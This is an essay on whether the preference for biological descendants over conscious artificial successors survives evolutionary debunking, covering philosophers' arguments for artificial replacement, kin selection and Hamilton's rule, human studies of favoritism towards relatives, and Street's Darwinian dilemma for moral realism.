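# Evolutionary Debunking of the Preference for Biological Descendants as Humanity's Successors

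## What does it mean to prefer biological descendants as successors?

The preference for biological descendants as humanity's successors is the wish or conviction that the world should pass to the offspring of people now alive. A successor is whoever holds humanity's place after those people, whether or not descended from them. A biological descendant is someone linked to a person now alive by an unbroken chain of biological reproduction. A robot is not a biological descendant, however closely it resembles someone's great-granddaughter. The difference has become a subject of dispute because some philosophers and computer scientists expect artificial beings to be able to take humanity's place, and a few would welcome it.

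People may tend to favor their own line because of kin selection, which is natural selection of a trait through its effects on relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. Some philosophers hold that an origin of this kind can leave a moral belief unjustified. Whether it does so here depends on what the preference is, and people who want "our descendants" to be humanity's successors may mean different things by it.

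### A choice between two futures

Suppose people alive today could decide whether the world in 300 years will belong to their biological descendants (Future D) or to artificial beings that people made (Future S). As far as possible, the two futures differ only in descent. Their populations are equally large, the members of both are conscious, and their lives go equally well. Nobody kills or coerces anyone on the way to either future. In Future S, people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, until a last small generation grows old in comfort among its artificial successors.

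The descent preference is a preference for biological descendants as successors because they are descendants, not because they would be happier, better or more like us. Someone who picks Future D has this preference, provided that no other consideration influenced the choice, while someone who is indifferent between the two futures lacks it.

This choice shows little about how strong the preference is, since even a slight one would settle a tie. Future S+ is the same as Future S except that the artificial beings are better off. Suppose average wellbeing is 100 in Future D and 100 + *k* in Future S+, and *k* rises until the chooser gives up Future D. Someone who switches as soon as *k* exceeds zero treats descent as a tie-breaker. Someone who switches at 30 would forgo 30 points of wellbeing per person for the sake of descent, and someone who never switches gives descent absolute priority.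 The scale is imaginary, and a high switching point might also come from thinking that extra wellbeing matters little once lives are good. Still, *k* could be large. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described digital "super-beneficiaries", minds that could draw far more wellbeing than humans can from the same resources. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to the idea, quotes their conclusion that total wellbeing would in the long run be much greater in a world populated by such minds.

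Biological descent is easy to confuse with belonging to the same species or having a similar mind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads all our successors to develop heritable traits that mark them as a new species, although they still speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our culture. They would be our biological descendants but not *Homo sapiens*. A laboratory could also conceivably compose a human genome from scratch and grow a child from it, who would be a member of *Homo sapiens* but would descend from nobody.

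Writers on existential risk often don't specify which of these properties they care about. Sauchelli quotes Toby Ord, who uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring about, and Hilary Greaves, who thinks it would not in itself be concerning if our successors evolved into a distinct species. The artificial beings of Future S might well count as humanity in Ord's sense, but that would not make them anyone's descendants, so a person could use the word as Ord does and still prefer Future D.

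Some cases don't fit neatly into either future. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AI to replace humanity from those who want "posthumans" that are extensions of present people, for example as minds uploaded to computers. An uploaded mind might carry on a person's memories without reproduction. A child with edited genes, by contrast, is still a biological descendant.

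### Concerns to set aside

Many objections to artificial successors have nothing to do with descent. The most obvious is the fear of dying. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a study of how the public judges human extinction, describes one view on which extinction is bad primarily because everyone now alive would die. Someone who holds only that view has no objection to Future S, where everyone now alive dies at the usual time. Hostility to AI successionists may not be about descent either. According to a definition from the news site Vox that Torres quotes, successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if that meant human extinction. People who recoil from this may be reacting to the violence it brings to mind.

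Doubting that artificial beings would be conscious is different from preferring biological descendants. If the artificial beings feel nothing, Future S contains no wellbeing, and people can reject it without any preference for descendants. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher plays down this doubt. He points out that people can't directly observe each other's experience and infer it from behavior, so they should do the same for artificial offspring that behave as humans do. But a human child also has the same kind of brain as its parents, which is further evidence of consciousness that a robot would lack. This doubt about what artificial beings are like is therefore reasonable, but the description of Future S assumes that they are conscious.

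Attachment to human culture or character is harder to remove, because people expect descendants to carry both. To test for it, we can imagine that the artificial beings in Future S keep up today's languages, music, jokes and scientific projects, while the descendants in Future D have dropped all of them for a way of life that no one today would recognize. Someone who now switches to Future S was attached to the culture, while someone who stays with Future D, even with some regret, cares about descent as such.

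### Four claims behind the preference

Partiality is giving extra weight to some individuals because of their connection to oneself. Impartiality is giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Most people are partial in daily life and see nothing wrong with it, but some have doubts. According to AI Frontiers, the philosopher Peter Singer admires the physician Paul Farmer, who saw a "failure of empathy" in himself because he cared less about strangers' children than about his own daughter.

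Most people would disagree with Farmer because of a moral intuition, which is a moral judgment that seems true without being inferred from a theory or argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of the intuition that people have special and stringent duties towards their family, and says an evolved tendency to favor kin may partly explain it. Future D may appeal to people partly because of this intuition. But someone who chooses Future D could be making at least four different claims.

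A woman who chooses Future D may simply like it more. She would be glad for the world to go to descendants, as she would be glad for the family farm to stay a farm, and she claims nothing beyond that. If her neighbor prefers the other future, neither of them is mistaken.

She may mean instead that she has a reason to favor her own descendants. Philosophers call this an agent-relative reason, because it refers to the person who has it. For example, I have a reason to help my child, and you have a matching reason to help yours. Such reasons don't establish which child matters more or which future is better. This claim also offers little to people without children, who have no descendants in either future. They would need a reason to favor *our* descendants as a group.

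A duty is more demanding than a reason, because failing in a duty is wrong unless something excuses it, while people can often decline to do what they have reason to do without acting wrongly. If there is a duty to leave the world to descendants, people who let Future S come about have failed in it, even if they did so gently. It is not obvious whom they have wronged, since the descendants they did not have never exist.

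Finally, she may think that Future D is simply the better world. This judgment is impersonal, so an observer from another galaxy, with relatives on neither side, ought to agree with it. Because the two futures contain the same amount of wellbeing, descent would have to add value of its own. Anyone who also thinks that Future D is better than Future S+ must think that descent adds enough value to outweigh *k*.

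An evolutionary explanation threatens the preference for biological descendants more if the preference is a belief than if it is a taste. A taste makes no claim that its history could discredit. For example, the taste for sugar probably owes much to our ancestors' need for calories, but nobody who learns this concludes that sugar doesn't taste good. A belief that one has a reason or a duty, or that one world is better than another, can be false. An evolutionary debunking argument tries to show that the process that produced such a belief had nothing to do with its truth, which ought to concern anyone who holds it.

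Likings are not entirely safe from the debunking argument. Some depend on beliefs and fade with them, and a person who learns where a liking came from may no longer want to be guided by it. Someone who escapes the argument by saying her preference is only a liking also can no longer tell people who favor Future S that they are wrong. She can ask them to take her wishes into account, as they would anyone's, and they can ask the same of her.

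The beliefs also differ from the liking in that something would have to make them true. Moral realism is the view that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, and antirealism denies this. A realist who thinks that descent matters thinks that it would matter even if no one cared about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still debated whether there are moral truths that people can know, and if there are, people may hold some of their moral beliefs because they have grasped those truths. An intuition about family could in principle have that sort of explanation, an evolutionary one, or a mixture of the two.

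### Who rejects the preference

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues directly for preferring artificial successors. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that the makers could fairly easily leave out much of what spoils human lives, such as bodily decay, cruelty and insatiable desires. He then adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which is that people should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

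Shiller defends the final clause with an argument from climate change. It seems wrong to enrich ourselves now by heating the planet. Yet a different policy would have led to different people being born, so those who suffer from the heat owe their existence to the policy, and it has not made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, that must be because choosing it means choosing a lower overall level of wellbeing over a higher one. In that case, he reasons, people should also expect to be required to choose the higher level when they can. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could turn them into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do. He concludes that once such beings are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and devote the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, leaves everyone free to have children, and calls replacement "the good and decent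 thing for us to do" without insisting that it is an obligation.

Shiller is in effect comparing Future D with a version of Future S+ that may also have more inhabitants. He considers it morally irrelevant that the inhabitants are made of silicon and that no one gave birth to them, and he likens attachment to our species to bias in favor of one's own sex or race. The three objections he answers at length concern the value of imperfection, the prospect of perfecting human beings, and the value of diversity. None of them is that human successors would be our descendants. Someone who claims an agent-relative reason to prefer descendants can accept everything he says about wellbeing and maintain that this reason still counts in favor of human successors. The comparison with racism does not refute that position, since most people who condemn racial favoritism think that a mother may favor her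 own child. Even a mere liking for descendants poses some difficulty for his argument, because his principle applies only where present people would give up comparatively little. He observes that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company, but people who badly want descendants would lose more than company.

Danaher reaches a milder conclusion, and his argument has little to do with the wellbeing of future generations. He starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that our lives get much of their meaning from the expectation that others will live on after us. Scheffler imagines that all humans have become infertile, though nobody dies early, and expects that people would despair, even over the end of family lines to which they have no personal tie. Danaher infers that meaning depends on the survival of beings with similar values and projects, not on biological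 connection. Artificial offspring could then sustain meaning too, perhaps better because they would be less fragile, though he allows that people might have both artificial and biological offspring. This inference is open to doubt because universal infertility removes both descendants and like-minded successors, so we cannot tell from people's despair which of the two they would miss. We could tell only from a case such as Future S, where one remains without the other.

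Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, reject the preference, at least in principle, because it is not impartial. They have no basis for choosing between Future D and Future S, and they favor Future S+. Others care more about intelligence than about wellbeing. AI Frontiers quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession" to AI. In 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), which cites Business Insider. Page's charge would not apply to someone who cared about descent and would accept descendants of any species. Andrew Critch, a UC Berkeley researcher cited by AI Frontiers, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect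 AI to be morally superior, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter for survival.

Some people who propose artificial successors do not reject the descent preference. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggested in 2024 that artificial beings might replace humanity after an unavoidable extinction. In that case Future D is unavailable, and the alternative to artificial successors is no successors at all. A person with a very strong descent preference can accept that proposal, just as someone whose relatives have all died can leave her house to a friend.

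## How does kin selection explain favoritism towards relatives, and do people behave as it predicts?

Evolution may well have shaped people's feelings about relatives, though it cannot have shaped their feelings about artificial successors in particular, since their ancestors never met any. The case for debunking the descent preference therefore begins with relatives. It needs a process by which selection could produce favoritism towards them, and some evidence that people show the kind of favoritism this process would produce.

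### How a gene for helping relatives can spread

Natural selection can favor a gene that inclines animals to give up food or safety for their relatives. Animals that do this tend to leave fewer offspring, which on its own should make the gene rarer. But a relative may carry a copy of the same gene, inherited from the same ancestor. If the help allows the relative to raise more offspring, some of them will carry the gene too, and it can become more common even though the helper has fewer offspring. Biologists call this way of explaining help the gene's point of view. The phrase is a metaphor, because genes have no aims, and helpers need not know that genes exist.

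The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how much costly help this process can sustain. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favors a helping trait when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises as a result. Money, comfort and gratitude matter only to the extent that they change those numbers. Relatedness, *r*, is how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to share the helper's genes.

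In an ordinary family tree, we can find *r* by counting the steps between relatives. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so each step between parent and child halves the chance that a given gene is shared through that line of descent. We trace each route between two relatives through a shared ancestor, multiply by 1/2 for every step, and add up the routes. Full siblings have a two-step route through their mother, which gives 1/4, and another through their father, so *r* is 1/2. Half-siblings have only one of these routes, so *r* is 1/4. A route between first cousins goes up to a parent, up to a grandparent, down to an aunt or uncle, and down to the cousin. Those four steps give 1/16, and cousins share two grandparents, so *r* is 1/8.

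Suppose that by helping, the helper has one fewer offspring and the recipient has three more. For a full sibling, *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so selection favors helping. For a first cousin, *rb* is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so selection works against it. Selection would favor helping the cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight offspring.

| Recipient | *r* | Benefit needed if the cost is 1 |
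|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Grandparent, half-sibling, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Second cousin | 1/32 | More than 32 |

Hamilton illustrated kin selection by saying he expected that nobody would give up their life for any single person, but that everyone would do so to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins (quoted in Dyble, Gardner and colleagues, 2018, *Inclusive fitness for in-laws*). This describes what selection would produce if kin selection were the only process at work. It is not literally true of humans, some of whom die for comrades or strangers.

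### Why relatedness depends on the population

Relatedness (*r*) measures only the DNA sharing that goes beyond the population average, so any two humans are not close relatives just because they have nearly all of their DNA in common. Koster (2018), in *Family ties*, notes that people often overlook this, and that *r* can be negative when two individuals are less alike than average. He adds that the family tree is usually a good enough guide to *r* in humans, whose populations tend to be well mixed.

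Comparing carriers of a helping gene with non-carriers shows why we subtract the average. Suppose that 60% of a population carries the gene, that each individual has one partner, and that carriers help their partners. Helping lowers a carrier's fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If partners meet at random, 60% of carriers have a partner who carries the gene, and so do 60% of non-carriers. Both groups therefore receive the same amount of help, but only carriers lose fitness by giving it, so the gene declines.

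Now suppose the partners are full siblings. In a simple model where each individual has one copy of each gene, 80% of carriers have a partner who also carries it, compared with 30% of non-carriers. Carriers gain 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 offspring on average and non-carriers gain 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the gene spreads. The difference between 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.5, the value of *r* for siblings. For first cousins, the figures are 65% and 52.5%, a difference of 1/8, and carriers gain fewer offspring than non-carriers.

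This difference is a special case of the relatedness formula in van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), *r* = Cov(*p*, *q*)/Var(*p*), where *p* is the individual's genetic score and *q* is its partner's. The formula measures how much the partner's genes differ from the average in the same way as the individual's own, so DNA that all humans share does not raise *r*.

### Counting offspring once

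Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive fitness because counting only an individual's own children misses the effects of helping relatives. Inclusive fitness counts the offspring that individuals add or subtract by their own actions, weighting the offspring of others by relatedness. If a woman has one child fewer so that her sister can have three more, her inclusive fitness rises by 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

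Inclusive fitness credits help only to the person who gave it. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain that this is easy to get wrong. A helpful woman is likely to have helpful sisters, so she may receive help as well as give it. Crediting her with both the children she has thanks to her sisters and the children her sisters have thanks to her counts each act of help twice. Suppose helping leaves a woman with 1 fewer child and gives a full sibling 1.5 more. The correct figure is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the helping trait declines. The double count gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the trait will spread.

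Selection can increase inclusive fitness even if nobody cares about it. A mother who loves her baby and wants only its welfare may behave just as she would if she were trying to pass on her genes.

### The dispute over the rule

Biologists have argued for decades about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. Van Veelen quotes critics who think it "almost never holds" and defenders who call inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Much of the disagreement concerns help whose effect depends on what the recipient does. In the examples so far, an act of help adds the same number of offspring whoever receives it. But two animals that hunt together might make a large kill only when both cooperate.

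To cover such cases, van Veelen uses a longer rule that goes back to the biologist David Queller. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is *rb* + *r*′*d* > *c*, where *d* is the extra gain when both partners help and *r*′ is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, which rises as helpers become more common. For siblings with *c* = 1, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, selection favors helping only once more than a quarter of the population helps, so relatedness, cost and benefit alone don't determine whether the trait spreads.

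Defenders of the original rule can still write this case as *rb* > *c* by calculating average costs and benefits statistically. Van Veelen agrees that the inequality then always gives the right direction of change, but he objects that a rule that doesn't mention relatives also does, provided one counts their effect as part of the cost. The original rule loses its meaning in such cases because *b* and *c* change as the trait spreads and no longer describe what an act of help does. His general version is a family of rules, one for each way behavior can affect the number of offspring. The original rule is the one in this family for effects that simply add up, and he reports a consensus that it works there.

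Lutz Fromhage, Michael Jennions and colleagues object to inclusive fitness for another reason. They imagine a father who can save only one of his two drowning children. He raised child A without help and child B with help from others. If inclusive fitness excludes the offspring people owe to others' help, child B doesn't count and the father should save child A, which is absurd. They propose replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring and adds the individual's effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

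Wild and West reply that this misreads the theory. The calculation removes only the help that sets one individual's surroundings apart from the population average, so both children count equally. They also argue that folk inclusive fitness counts offspring twice. Fromhage and Jennions correct for this by asking what would change if the individual alone acted differently, but Wild and West show for one example that this correction leads back to inclusive fitness. Their reply on the drowning children is convincing, although they are defending a theory that both have used for years and the other side may yet respond.

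The debunker doesn't need to take a side, because a debunking argument requires only the claim that selection favored care for close kin, and everyone in this dispute accepts that it can. They disagree about which formula best describes the process and which quantity organisms seem built to maximize. Parental care is the safest case for the debunker, because a human baby dies without it, so the benefit is enormous.

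Kin selection can favor helping relatives, but it takes evidence to show that it did, because a high *r* does not guarantee help. Relatives that stay in the same place also compete with one another for food and space. In a model that Wild and West simulated, this competition made cooperation harder to sustain, even though staying put raised relatedness. Some of the evidence for kin selection comes from other animals. For example, *At 4.5 but not 5.5 years, children favor kin when the stakes...* (Spokes and Spelke, 2018) mentions that Belding's ground squirrels give alarm calls about predators more often when the calls benefit relatives. For humans, researchers have to look at how people treat their families.

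### Experiments on helping relatives

Hamilton's rule is about help that requires a sacrifice from the helper, so *Kinship and altruism* (2007) objects to studies that only ask people whom they would help. It reports an experiment in which participants from two cultures held a "wall-sit", sitting against a wall without a chair so that their thighs took the weight, which soon hurts. The longer a participant held the position, the more money a particular person received.

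According to Spokes and Spelke's summary of the results, people held the posture longest when the money was for themselves. They held it longer for a parent or sibling than for a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew, and longer for parents and siblings than for friends or a charity. Hamilton's rule predicts this order. However, effort did not fall in exact proportion to relatedness, perhaps because cultures value relatives differently or because the posture is too crude a measure. The participants also knew who would get the money, so affection, a sense of duty or an evolved bias could each have motivated them.

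Spokes and Spelke tested whether young children make a similar effort. They recruited 24 children aged about 4.5 and 24 aged about 5.5 in the Boston area. The children picked the odd one out from sets of six shapes and won a sticker for each correct answer. After a round for themselves, they played two more rounds for other people, who could be a parent, a sibling, a friend or an unfamiliar child. The puzzles got harder, and the children could stop whenever they liked. The experimenter who sat with them in these rounds didn't know who would get the stickers, and so was less likely to influence them by accident.

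The younger children attempted more puzzles for relatives than for non-relatives (*p* = 0.044) and solved more of them (*p* = 0.038). They also played somewhat longer for relatives, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.083). The older children showed no difference on any measure. Spokes and Spelke suggest that the game may have been too easy for the older group to count as a sacrifice. They also point out that if children learned to favor relatives through experience, the older children should have favored them at least as much as the younger ones did.

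These results are fragile because the evidence for favoritism comes from 24 children, and the statistical test treated each child's two rounds as if they came from different children. Spokes and Spelke also found no significant difference when they compared the age groups directly, so it is uncertain whether the preference disappears at age 5.5. Earlier research on sharing found the opposite pattern, with children starting to favor siblings over friends at about that age.

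Kinship seems to matter more when more is at stake. In *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994) compared hypothetical life-or-death help with everyday favors and found that people gave less weight to kinship for the favors. For favors, they also preferred to help the sick over the healthy and the poor over the wealthy. The participants were students in the United States and Japan, according to a Lumen Learning textbook. Spokes and Spelke cite later work in which higher stakes made people less willing to help friends and acquaintances but not relatives.

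Hamilton's rule does not predict this by itself, because making both the cost and the benefit ten times larger does not change whether *rb* exceeds *c*. The pattern makes sense if people help friends largely because friends return favors. Someone who gives up a kidney or runs into a burning house may never get the favor back, so that motive weakens as the danger grows. The genetic benefit of saving a brother does not depend on his returning the favor. This explanation is plausible, but it requires a theory about friendship in addition to kin selection.

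Booysen, Guvuriro and colleagues (2018), in *Putting a premium on altruism*, asked 113 South African students to imagine the 100 people closest to them, ranked by closeness, and to choose between a sum for themselves and 160 rand for the person at a particular rank. The sum offered to the student fell in steps from 180 rand to nothing, and the point at which students switched showed how much they would give up. They gave up more for parents and siblings than for relatives with an *r* of 1/4 or 1/8. The amounts they gave up for those two groups of more distant relatives did not differ significantly, although one group is twice as closely related to the student as the other.

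After allowing for how close the relationship was, students gave up about 45 rand more for a romantic partner than for neighbors, acquaintances and strangers, the largest such premium in the experiment. Partners are not usually genetic relatives, so simple relatedness can't explain this. The money game itself also calls for some caution. Booysen and colleagues dropped nearly a fifth of the responses because the students switched back and forth. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, found that generosity in economic games did not reliably go together with food sharing, visiting or shared work among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia.

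### Travel and everyday help

People spend time and money visiting relatives without an experimenter asking them to. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, surveyed 355 German and Dutch people, who listed 4,867 living biological relatives. For each relative, participants reported how recently they had met, how long the journey took, and how close they felt on a scale of 1 to 10. The travel analysis excluded relatives who lived with the participants.

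People traveled much further to keep up weekly contact with parents, children and siblings than with other relatives. Pollet and colleagues report this as a ratio, which converts to about an 82% chance that a person traveled further for a relative with an *r* of 1/2 than for one with an *r* of 1/4. The chance was 92% when the more distant relative was a second cousin. Monthly contact followed the same order, with smaller differences.

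Relatedness may have little direct effect on favoritism towards relatives. The psychologists Josephine Korchmaros and David Kenny have argued that people help relatives because they feel emotionally close to them, and feel close because they have spent so much time together. If so, relatedness should make no difference among relatives who feel equally close. When Pollet and colleagues allowed for closeness, this mostly held for distant relatives. Aunts no longer had a significant advantage over cousins in weekly contact, although some advantage remained in monthly contact. But parents, children and siblings still had more contact than everyone else.

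Some researchers call this remaining advantage a "kinship premium". It could reflect an evolved response to immediate family, a sense of duty to aging parents, or the difficulty of measuring closeness with a single number from 1 to 10. An explanation based on closeness can also be compatible with kin selection. Selection works on behavior through feelings, and a tendency to become attached to the people one grows up with would have directed help towards relatives for most of human history. Korchmaros and Kenny's account competes with kin selection only if this tendency has some other origin.

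Much of the help people give relatives is mundane. Koster studied everyday help in Arang Dak, a village of 279 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. He read out the names of the other adults to each of 108 villagers, who said which of them gave practical support, such as food, firewood, a canoe or help in the fields, at least once a month. He analyzed support between households and found that genetic relatives were more likely to help each other.

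Helping relatives more than others is not, by itself, good evidence for kin selection. Relatives often live near one another, know each other well and can count on getting help back, so they would make good exchange partners even if genes played no role. Koster therefore tested a more specific prediction. Since help does more for people in need, kin selection predicts that it should go mainly from better-off villagers to poorer relatives, but his data only weakly supported this. Pairs of households helped each other, and this reciprocity remained strong after he accounted for kinship and distance. The weak result may be partly because he measured help between households. Over 90% of people within a household named each other as helpers, so he may have missed most help for close kin.

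### In-laws and family norms

Families also include people who are not genetic relatives. Dyble and colleagues argue that helping in-laws can still pass on one's genes, because the benefit ultimately depends on the recipient's future children, who get genes from both parents. A woman has no special genetic tie to her brother's wife, but the couple's children will be her nieces and nephews.

They account for this by replacing *r* in Hamilton's rule with a coefficient of shared reproductive interest, *s*. This is the sum of one's relatedness to the recipient and to the recipient's mate, divided by 1 plus one's relatedness to one's own mate. For a brother's wife it is (0 + 1/2)/(1 + 0) = 1/2, the same as for the brother. For a faithful spouse it is 1, because the recipient's mate is oneself. So the South African students' generosity towards their partners need not conflict with the theory, though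 love and the expectation of a shared life would explain it just as well.

This is a derivation, not a test, and a theory that can explain help for spouses and in-laws as well as blood relatives risks being able to explain any pattern of help. But it does predict that a woman will help her brother's wife more than the wife helps her, because the woman has a genetic interest in her brother's children, while the wife has none in the woman's children. If sisters-in-law turn out to help each other equally, something besides shared reproduction must be involved.

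People may help distant relatives because their community expects them to. Jones (2016), in *Socially Enforced Nepotism*, distinguishes this kind of help from help given out of personal attachment. Attachment mostly benefits close family, but conventions can reach much further. Anthropologists have described people who turn up among remote members of their clan and receive food and protection simply because they are kin. Relatedness (*r*) at such distances is close to zero, so Hamilton's rule in its simple form would predict almost no help.

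Jones uses a game to show how rules could strengthen an evolved bias. Two brothers can each help a third, and each helps only if the other does too. Jones replaces relatedness, *r*, with (1 + 6*p*)/(2 + 8*p*), where *p* is how common the gene for this conditional strategy is. The value rises from 1/2 when the gene is very rare to 7/10 when everyone has it. Suppose each helper gives up 1 unit for every 1.5 the third brother gains. Brothers who decide independently should not help, because half of 1.5 is only 0.75, which is less than 1. Brothers who hold each other to a bargain should help, but only once more than half of the population carries the gene, so the gene can't spread from a single mutation under these conditions. In a larger model, where people reward those with a reputation for generosity, Jones finds that groups with only modest relatedness can sustain generous norms.

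If he is right, people help family partly because others would think badly of them if they didn't, and this could explain many of the findings above. The participants in the posture experiment surely knew that people are supposed to do more for a brother than for a charity. Norms are less likely to explain why four-year-olds persist at a puzzle, although children that age have often been told to be nice to their siblings. The difference matters to the debunker because a belief that comes from social training has a cultural history as well as a biological one, and a debunking argument would have to cover both.

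### Cues of kinship

People can't perceive one another's genes, so any bias towards relatives that selection gave them must rely on signs that usually accompanied relatedness. Koster describes a consensus that humans and other primates recognize kin mainly by association. A child can use its mother to identify siblings, since anyone else she looks after is probably a full or half-sibling. Pollet and colleagues likewise suggest that living together for years, or seeing one's mother care for a newborn, might set off responses to parents and siblings that cousins never trigger.

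To find out whether people respond to these signs or to relatedness itself, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as an adopted brother who grew up in the same house but is not genetically related. Most studies have few such cases. Pollet and colleagues, for instance, excluded step-relatives, in-laws and adopted relatives because they made up less than 2.5% of those listed.

The reverse case occurs in Arang Dak, where some children come from affairs and so have half-siblings in another household. The village generally knows who the father is, and the children take his surname. Koster found that these households were less likely to help each other than their relatedness would suggest, so known genetic ties don't seem to be enough to bring households together. The half-siblings did not grow up together, which would weaken any attachment that depends on association. But the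 father's wife also has good reason to resent the arrangement, and Koster's data can't separate the effect of her anger from that of growing up apart.

Close friends provide some of the cues of kinship without being related. Ackerman, Kenrick and Schaller (2007), in *Is friendship akin to kinship?*, asked people how they would feel about sexual contact with relatives, friends and strangers, since disgust at incest also depends on recognizing kin. Women's responses to friends and relatives were more alike than men's were. Ackerman and colleagues think that close friendship may sometimes engage the same psychological processes as kinship. This is easier to explain if those processes respond to familiarity and trust than if they detect genes.

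The study of children in Boston supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In earlier research that Spokes and Spelke describe, many 4.5-year-olds answered at random when asked factual questions about brothers, sisters and friends. If the children who worked harder for their families understood these words no better, they were probably responding to particular people they lived with rather than to an idea of kinship.

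Adults do understand genetic kinship, and they can learn from a birth certificate or a DNA test that a stranger is their brother. Koster doubts that such information motivates people as strongly as a shared childhood does. The human evidence is therefore good for a strong bias towards parents, children and siblings, weaker for a steady decline across more distant relatives, and weakest for any response to shared genes as such. Biological descendants born centuries from now will never share a home with anyone alive today, so people today can know them as kin only through facts about ancestry.

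## How would an evolutionary origin undermine a belief in favoring kin?

An intelligent animal with a different way of life might have a different idea of duty. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees. Worker bees kill their brothers, and queens kill the daughters that could become queens. He therefore expected that these people's unmarried women would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. These people would also have a conscience, and a woman might feel guilty for sparing her brother.

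Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, replied in 1872 that a "superior bee" would surely want a milder way to control the population. He seems to have thought that a sufficiently intelligent bee would question its instincts. Darwin was less confident, because he believed that many human societies had controlled their numbers by killing baby girls.

Darwin used the example to explain where a conscience comes from, and he didn't conclude that human ideas of duty are unjustified. But the example can be used to argue that they are. If the bee-like people feel certain that they should kill their brothers only because this once helped hives survive, their certainty is no evidence that they should. Human certainty about favoring one's own children may have a similar history, so we need some reason to trust it more than theirs.

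### Street's dilemma for realists

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, extends this doubt to human values in general. She starts from six judgments that people have accepted in many times and places:

- It counts in favor of an action that it would help one survive.
- It counts in favor of an action that it would benefit a family member.
- People owe more help to their own children than to complete strangers.
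- If someone treats you well, you have a reason to treat them well in return.
- Altruistic people deserve admiration, praise and reward.
- If someone harms you deliberately, you have a reason to shun them or seek their punishment.

Street thinks that kin selection explains the judgments about family members and children, while the advantages of trading favors explain those about gratitude, praise and punishment. The common judgments are the ones that would have helped our ancestors leave offspring. People could in principle have believed the opposite, for instance that they owe more to strangers than to their own children. If such beliefs were common, that would be strong evidence that selection had not shaped human values much. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel drawn to protect their young and to help those who have helped them. Street admits that this history is partly speculative, and she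 presents her conclusions as conditional on its being roughly right.

Selection can't have favored the judgment about children directly. It changes only traits that vary with genes, and whether someone accepts a moral statement probably depends more on culture and upbringing. Street therefore distinguishes full judgments from what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective feelings that something calls for a response. An animal can have these without language. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may experience a threat to its infant as demanding protection. Language and reflection came much later, and people use them to put such feelings into words and sometimes to reject the feelings.

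Selection has therefore influenced moral judgments only indirectly, but Street thinks its influence is still enormous, because different tendencies would have led to different judgments. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mother soon accepts the killer as a mate. If humans had evolved similarly, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing another man's children, and women might not hold it against them. Their considered moral views would presumably differ too.

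Street's argument depends on the claim that particular feelings shaped particular moral judgments, not merely that people evolved the ability to make such judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people might have evolved that ability and still work out what to judge by thinking, much as they do in physics. The claim about feelings is more plausible for the duty to look after one's children than for, say, the freedom of the press.

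Her dilemma is for moral realists, who think that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. They have to say either that natural selection had nothing to do with those truths or that it somehow led people towards them.

Suppose natural selection had nothing to do with moral truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because it could end up in so many other places. Selection might likewise have given people true moral beliefs by chance, but it is much more likely that most of their moral beliefs are wrong, which few realists want to accept.

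A realist can reply that people can correct their evolved values through reflection, and that over the centuries they have changed many of them this way, as Sidgwick's superior bee would have done. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence but doesn't think it solves the problem. People can test a moral judgment only against the facts and their other moral judgments. If selection has distorted those other judgments too, the test is unreliable. Her answer is strong if the distortion affects nearly everything people value, but if it affects only some judgments, such as those about family, people could use the sound ones to correct the rest.

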